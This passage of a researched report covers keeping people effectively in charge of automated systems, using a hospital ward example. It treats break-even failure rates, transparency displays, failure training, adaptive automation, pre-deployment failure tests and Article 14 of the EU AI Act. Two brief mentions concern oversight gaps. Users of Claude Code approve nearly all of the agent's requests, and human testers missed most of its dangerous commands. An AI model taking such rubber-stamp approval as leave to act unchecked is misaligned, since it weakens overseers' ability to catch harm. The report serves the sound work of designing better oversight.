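Giving decisions back to people can also backfire when they are overloaded. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed when they had recently rated their workload or fatigue above their own average. The researchers warn that less automation can cause overload and fatigue. A hospital that gives decisions back to a doctor with 30 patients might therefore leave her less able to cope with a failure. The students' ratings predicted their performance, but this does not prove that workload caused the misses.

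Finally, the person may make worse choices than the system. Some of the airline pilots who drew their own routes flew into headwinds they had not looked up, and Anthropic's testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands than its automatic classifier did. If people add more mistakes than they catch, a human decision makes the outcome worse. To find out, a designer needs error rates for the person and the system on the same cases.

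### When more automation is worth its failures

A designer who can estimate those rates can turn Sheridan and Parasuraman's weighing of gains against losses into a break-even failure rate. Suppose that the more automated version gains an extra amount *B* in each case it gets right and loses an extra amount *C* in each case it gets wrong, and that both versions fail at the rate *p*. Since (1 − *p*) × *B* has to exceed *p* × *C*, the extra automation pays only while

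*p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommendation saves a doctor 7 seconds when it is right and adds 120 seconds when it is wrong. The break-even failure rate is 7 / (7 + 120), or about 5.5%.

| Failure rate | Time gained per 100 cases | Time lost per 100 cases | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 686 seconds | 240 seconds | 446 seconds gained |
| 5.5% | 662 seconds | 660 seconds | About even |
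| 10% | 630 seconds | 1,200 seconds | 570 seconds lost |

The rule assumes that both versions fail equally often, but automating another stage can create new ways to fail, such as recommending the wrong dose. *To automate or not to automate advocating the cliff edge principle* notes more generally that information technology introduced new types of error instead of simply reducing errors.

New failures can cancel most of the time saved by adding recommendations. Suppose the diagnostic software is wrong in 4% of cases and adding recommendations raises the failure rate to 5%. At 5%, the rule gives an average gain of 0.65 seconds per case. But in one case out of 100, the software now fails where the simpler version would have been correct. If a case takes 60 seconds longer when the output is wrong, even with the simpler version, the average gain falls by 0.6 seconds, to 0.05 seconds per case.

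Weighing a death against time saved is much harder than adding up seconds. Suppose a hospital decides that one extra failure is a million times as bad as one correct recommendation is good. The break-even failure rate is then about one in a million. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the hospital would need about three million cases in a row without a failure, compared with 53 for the 5.5% threshold. Its patients and software would change long before it had collected three million cases.

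Even a well-measured failure rate can rise when the software is used on a kind of patient it was not built for, and a single fault can affect every patient on the ward on the same day. *C* can also change. In the simulated battle by Rovira and colleagues, decision aids did more harm than the information aid only when they were usually right. If people check a system less as it improves, each remaining failure does more harm, and a designer who measured *C* on an early version will underestimate it.

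A designer who can't estimate *C* can still use the rule when the answer is not close. They can work out how large *C* would have to be to outweigh the benefit, then ask whether a loss of that size is plausible.

### Showing what the system is doing

In this research, transparency means showing people what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A common scheme has three levels. On the ward, the lowest level would show the recommended drug and dose. The next would add the reasons, such as the readings behind the diagnosis. The highest would add the expected result, for example that blood pressure should rise within ten minutes, and how uncertain that result is.

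The most systematic summary of the evidence, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), reviews 17 experiments. In six of them, people had to accept or reject proposals from an automated agent, such as a plan for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. Three found that people with more transparent agents were better both at accepting correct proposals and at rejecting incorrect ones, and another found no effect. None of the six found that greater transparency increased workload. People with more transparent agents evaluated proposals faster in some experiments and slower in another.

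Transparency seems to help people when automation gives wrong advice, without reducing the benefit they get from correct advice. The National Academies slides suggest that it may therefore be a "free lunch". They cite a separate review by Wickens, Helton and others, in which 12 of 15 studies found that transparency reduced the harm from automation failures, and sometimes eliminated it. This count doesn't show how large the reductions were.

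Three experiments on nuclear plant operation by Skraaning and Jamieson, discussed by van de Merwe and colleagues, show that display design affects operators' performance. In two of them, the displays showed automatic activity next to the plant components it affected, along with other information about the controllers. Licensed operators responded faster, detected more problems and found the work less complex. In the third, an automated agent started up the whole plant, and separate screens showed its past and current steps. These screens did not improve awareness or workload, and operators became worse at detecting deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the screens drew attention away from the plant, and that operators could not watch both the plant and the agent.

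Other null results include an experiment in which adding a purpose (to avoid a collision) to a robot's explanations of its turns did not improve people's awareness. The evidence is also weakest for tasks in which people only monitor, which is their role in highly automated systems. Twelve of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the task.

A language model's fluent explanation helps a doctor catch a mistake only if she can check it against something else. The ward's software could show which readings the model used, which were missing, and what should happen next if the diagnosis is right. A specific prediction is especially useful. If the model predicts that the patient's blood pressure will rise within ten minutes and it doesn't, the doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis without having to find the flaw in the explanation.

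*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* argues that the display must convey the system's state both during breakdowns and when the automation works as designed but the outcome is still unsafe. For example, a display that showed when the last reliable reading arrived would help the doctor notice that the blood-pressure cuff had slipped off a patient's arm.

### Training that includes failures

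People can also learn to expect failures by experiencing some in training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. The students used the simulated life-support system from the other Berlin experiments. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and listed the actions to take, which the students carried out by hand.

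The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of them, it then missed two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they learned about both. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Later it missed another, and at the end it gave a false diagnosis.

| | Only warned about failures | Warned, and experienced misses in training |
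|---|---|---|
| Information requests per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to act on the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to act on the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

A warning by itself did little to prepare people for the first miss. After that miss, the students who had only been warned did about as well as the others, because they had now seen the aid fail. Training therefore let students first see the aid fail where it could do no harm. On a ward, such training could protect the first patient whose bleeding the software misses.

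The benefit was limited to the kind of failure the students had practised. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Conversely, in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, false diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. A hospital's training would have to include wrong advice, missed cases and shutdowns, because practice with one may not prepare staff for the others.

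These results fit fairly well with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Practice with failures can make some errors less common, but it doesn't eliminate them. The table also shows that students who had experienced misses requested about a third more information while the aid was working correctly, which leaves less attention for other tasks.

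Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS system, and conclude that an organisation's processes and policies influence automation bias, as well as its training. A ward manager who expects doctors to accept the software's advice could undo the effect of a good training course.

### Making it easier to check

Most of the students followed the false diagnosis, even though they could have disproved it by opening a few readings. On average, students opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the needed readings during the earlier, correct diagnoses, compared with 49% for those who followed the false one.

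Optional checking tools therefore tend to help the people who already check. This comparison cannot show that more checking would have kept the other students from following the false diagnosis, since the careful students may have differed in other ways. About a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading that could disprove it.

A designer can reduce the effort by putting the most informative evidence next to the recommendation. If the software reports septic shock, it could show the patient's blood count on the same screen, because a fall in red cells would suggest bleeding. The side-view radar display that Trapsilawati tested worked in a similar way and helped controllers cope with a bad recommendation. Extra evidence crowds the screen, so the designer has to predict which evidence will matter. A tool that people open themselves can cover more possibilities,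 but they have to suspect a problem before they use it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A stricter design hides the advice until the person has recorded a judgement. For example, a doctor examines the patient and enters a diagnosis before seeing the software's suggestion. If the two differ, she has a specific reason to look again.

The research that Columbia University described supports this order, because people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. The order might also help with the problem of looking without seeing, because the software's diagnosis can't shape what a doctor expects to find if she reads the results first.

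Requiring doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the software's recommendation uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save, since they now do the full diagnosis as well as a comparison. They may also defend a wrong first answer against good advice. Some will enter a quick guess just to see the recommendation, which leaves a record of an independent judgement that nobody made.

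One compromise is to hide the software's advice in only a random sample of cases, such as one in ten. Doctors would keep practising unaided diagnosis with about a tenth of the burden of hiding the advice every time, and the hospital would learn how often they and the software disagree. But this would protect patients in the other nine cases only if the practice changed how doctors handled those cases.

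### Changing the degree of automation during the work

Under every measure so far, the system does the same share of the work all day. Adaptive automation changes that share as circumstances change. The ward's software might only describe patients' conditions on a quiet afternoon, then start recommending treatments when several patients deteriorate at once.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with either unchanging automation or manual work. Adaptive automation improved task performance by a standardised difference of about 0.35, and safety and failure management by about 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). It reduced workload by about 0.50.

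These figures are rough. All three intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be an odd coincidence, since each outcome draws on a different set of studies. The safety measure also combines situation awareness, detection of critical events and recovery from failures, so it is not an estimate of take-over performance. Several studies found little or no benefit. Sauer and others (2012), for example, found no clear advantage for any mode of automation on the main task when stress was low.

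How the system decides when to change the automation seems to matter. In Johnson's analysis, the largest gains came from triggers based on the person's state, such as workload, and the smallest from triggers based on performance. Sauer's experiments suggest a possible reason, since taking over whenever people made mistakes sometimes increased their workload, fatigue and anxiety. Under high stress, people who could change the automation themselves used more active strategies and felt more confident than those whose system changed it for them.

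A system that responds to a person's state first has to detect it, and the results from Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this is difficult. They paused the simulation every three minutes and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. Students who trusted the automation more than usual later resolved more of the conflicts it missed. In an earlier study by the same team, students who trusted it more than usual took longer to resolve missed conflicts. A system that treated rising trust as a warning sign would therefore have suited the earlier study but not the later one. Workload predicted nothing in the earlier study but predicted accuracy in the later one.

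Few hospitals would interrupt a doctor every three minutes to ask how tired she is. Physiological signals would avoid the interruption, and *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* is an example of this approach. Griffiths and colleagues caution that such signals do not always reliably indicate a person's mental state.

Even a perfect measure of fatigue would not settle how much help the system should give. Giving a tired doctor more help would get her through the shift but leave her more dependent on software that might fail. Giving her less would keep her involved but add to a workload she already struggles with. Griffiths and colleagues mention both responses. The choice depends on whether overload or an automation failure is the more likely danger, and failure rates are unknown.

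Frequent changes can also confuse people about who is doing what. Kahn and colleagues recommend keeping a system's design consistent and clearly explaining any departure to existing users. An adaptive system could follow this advice by displaying its current mode, announcing each change, and letting the doctor reverse it immediately.

There is even less evidence on lost skill. Only two of Johnson's 35 studies tested how well people did the task by hand after they had used adaptive automation. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

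### Why an approval button is not enough

Many designers try to keep a human in the loop by adding a button that the person must press before the system acts. Experiments on taking over from automation suggest that this does little to keep people involved. In both the Berlin experiment and Endsley and Kiris's navigation study, people had the most trouble taking over after using a system that acted only with their consent.

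Approving is a different task from choosing. A doctor who chooses a treatment has to consider what is wrong, what the options are and how this patient might respond, but a doctor can approve one after reading only the name of the drug. Automation therefore changes what is left for the person to do. The article on air traffic controllers and brain–computer interfaces criticises the assumption that automation simply substitutes a machine's activity for a person's, calling it the "substitution myth". Pressing a button to approve a treatment gives a doctor no practice in diagnosis, treatment or the use of equipment.

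An approval button gives people a chance to stop a mistake, but they may not use it. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of the agent's requests, and testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Lowering people's trust might not help much. According to the National Academies slides, people will use automation they don't trust if their workload is high or their employer requires it.

Approval works better when it depends on something the doctor can only know by looking at the case. Before ordering a drug to raise blood pressure, the software could ask her for the most likely alternative diagnosis, or ask her to choose the dose. Answering such questions every time would soon become routine, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions that are dangerous and hard to reverse. Harmless actions could go ahead without approval, which would leave people fewer requests to read.

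Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. A doctor who approves everything within two seconds probably isn't reading much. But as with Claude Code, a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, so a hospital also needs to know how doctors respond when the software is wrong.

### Testing before deployment

The most direct way to find out is to make the system fail in a simulation before anyone relies on it with real patients. Doctors should first use the system long enough to develop their normal habits. Testers would then introduce different failures without warning, varying which failure each doctor faces first.

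| Test | What happens in the simulation | What testers record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The software reports septic shock, but the patient is bleeding | How many doctors give the drug, and which results they opened beforehand |
| Wrong recommendation | The diagnosis is right, but the recommended dose is ten times too high | How many doctors order that dose |
| Missed case | The patient starts to bleed and no alert appears | How long doctors take to notice |
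| Unannounced withdrawal | The software stops working in the middle of a shift | How quickly and accurately doctors diagnose and treat by hand |

A comparison group of doctors should treat the same simulated patients without the software. Otherwise, a hospital might learn that 30% of doctors followed the software's wrong diagnosis, but not how many would have made the same mistake unaided. The trial of ChatGPT-4o with physicians in Pakistan had no such group.

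A hospital choosing between two versions should test both. The difference between their results when the software is correct gives *B* in the expected-cost rule, and the difference when it fails gives *C*. The hospital needs another source for the failure rate, because the testers set that rate in the simulation.

These tests need more people than most experiments in this field had. Suppose that 20% of doctors follow a wrong diagnosis when the software gives only the diagnosis, and 40% follow it when the software also recommends a drug. A hospital would need about 80 doctors using each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing the same ten doctors repeatedly would not make up for having too few, but hospitals that buy the same software could pool their results.

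Larwood and colleagues offer a way to choose which failures to test. They draw a diagram of each point where information passes between a person and an AI system, list what could go wrong there, and trace the causes and consequences. Their invented example is an aid that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into an airport's schedule. Its recommendation might keep changing or take the controller too long to understand. The controller could then start ignoring the aid, or follow it without understanding it. The researchers present no experiment, but their list includes problems that a test with only right and wrong answers would miss.

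A test with too many failures would make doctors unusually watchful, so the software would seem safer than it is. A test given after an hour's practice can't detect skill loss that takes months, so hospitals would need to repeat the withdrawal test once the software had been in use for some time. Those later sessions could also train doctors to handle failures, although doctors who had already taken part would no longer show how people react to a first unexpected failure.

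### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

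The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In the original Act, those products include medical devices.

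Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of what it calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. The Berlin training experiment suggests that awareness isn't enough, because 80% of the students who had only been warned about failures still didn't act on the first fault the aid missed. Providers could therefore supplement warnings with practice with failures.

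A stop button and a right to override would partly meet Article 14's list of abilities. It is harder to establish whether people can oversee the system "effectively", and Article 14 prescribes no experiment for doing so. The article also doesn't limit how many stages a provider may automate. Tests that inject errors and withdraw the automation without warning would give a provider much better evidence of effective oversight than a record of approvals.

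For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. A second person adds the most protection if she examines the images without knowing what her colleague decided. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and two people who both start from the system's match can easily make the same mistake.
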